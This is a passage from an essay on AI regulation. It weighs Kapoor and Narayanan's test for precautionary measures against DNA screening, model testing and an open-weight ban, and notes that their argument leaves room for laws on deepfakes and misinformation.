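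The test works well at the extremes. Hardly anyone objects in principle to a duty to report accidents, while a confidential order needs a very good justification. For measures in between, the test does not separate those Kapoor and Narayanan support from those they oppose. DNA suppliers are no more responsible for bioterrorism than AI developers are, and requiring suppliers to check their customers is just as precautionary as requiring developers to test their models. Resilience also sometimes requires restricting private companies before anyone has been hurt.

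The three measures in the middle of the table differ in how much they burden innocent people. Checks on DNA orders create some extra paperwork for honest laboratories. Testing delays a new model by weeks. A ban on open-weight models would take away benefits that AISI itself describes, such as keeping data private, adapting a model to a special task, and doing research that needs access to the parameters. The ban would also have to be extended constantly as training became cheaper.

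None of this weakens the case for laws against harms that AI already causes. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to rules on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. A person whose face appears in a fake pornographic video can identify the harm, and often the website that published it. Legislators can act on that evidence without forecasting a catastrophe, though a law against misinformation would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.
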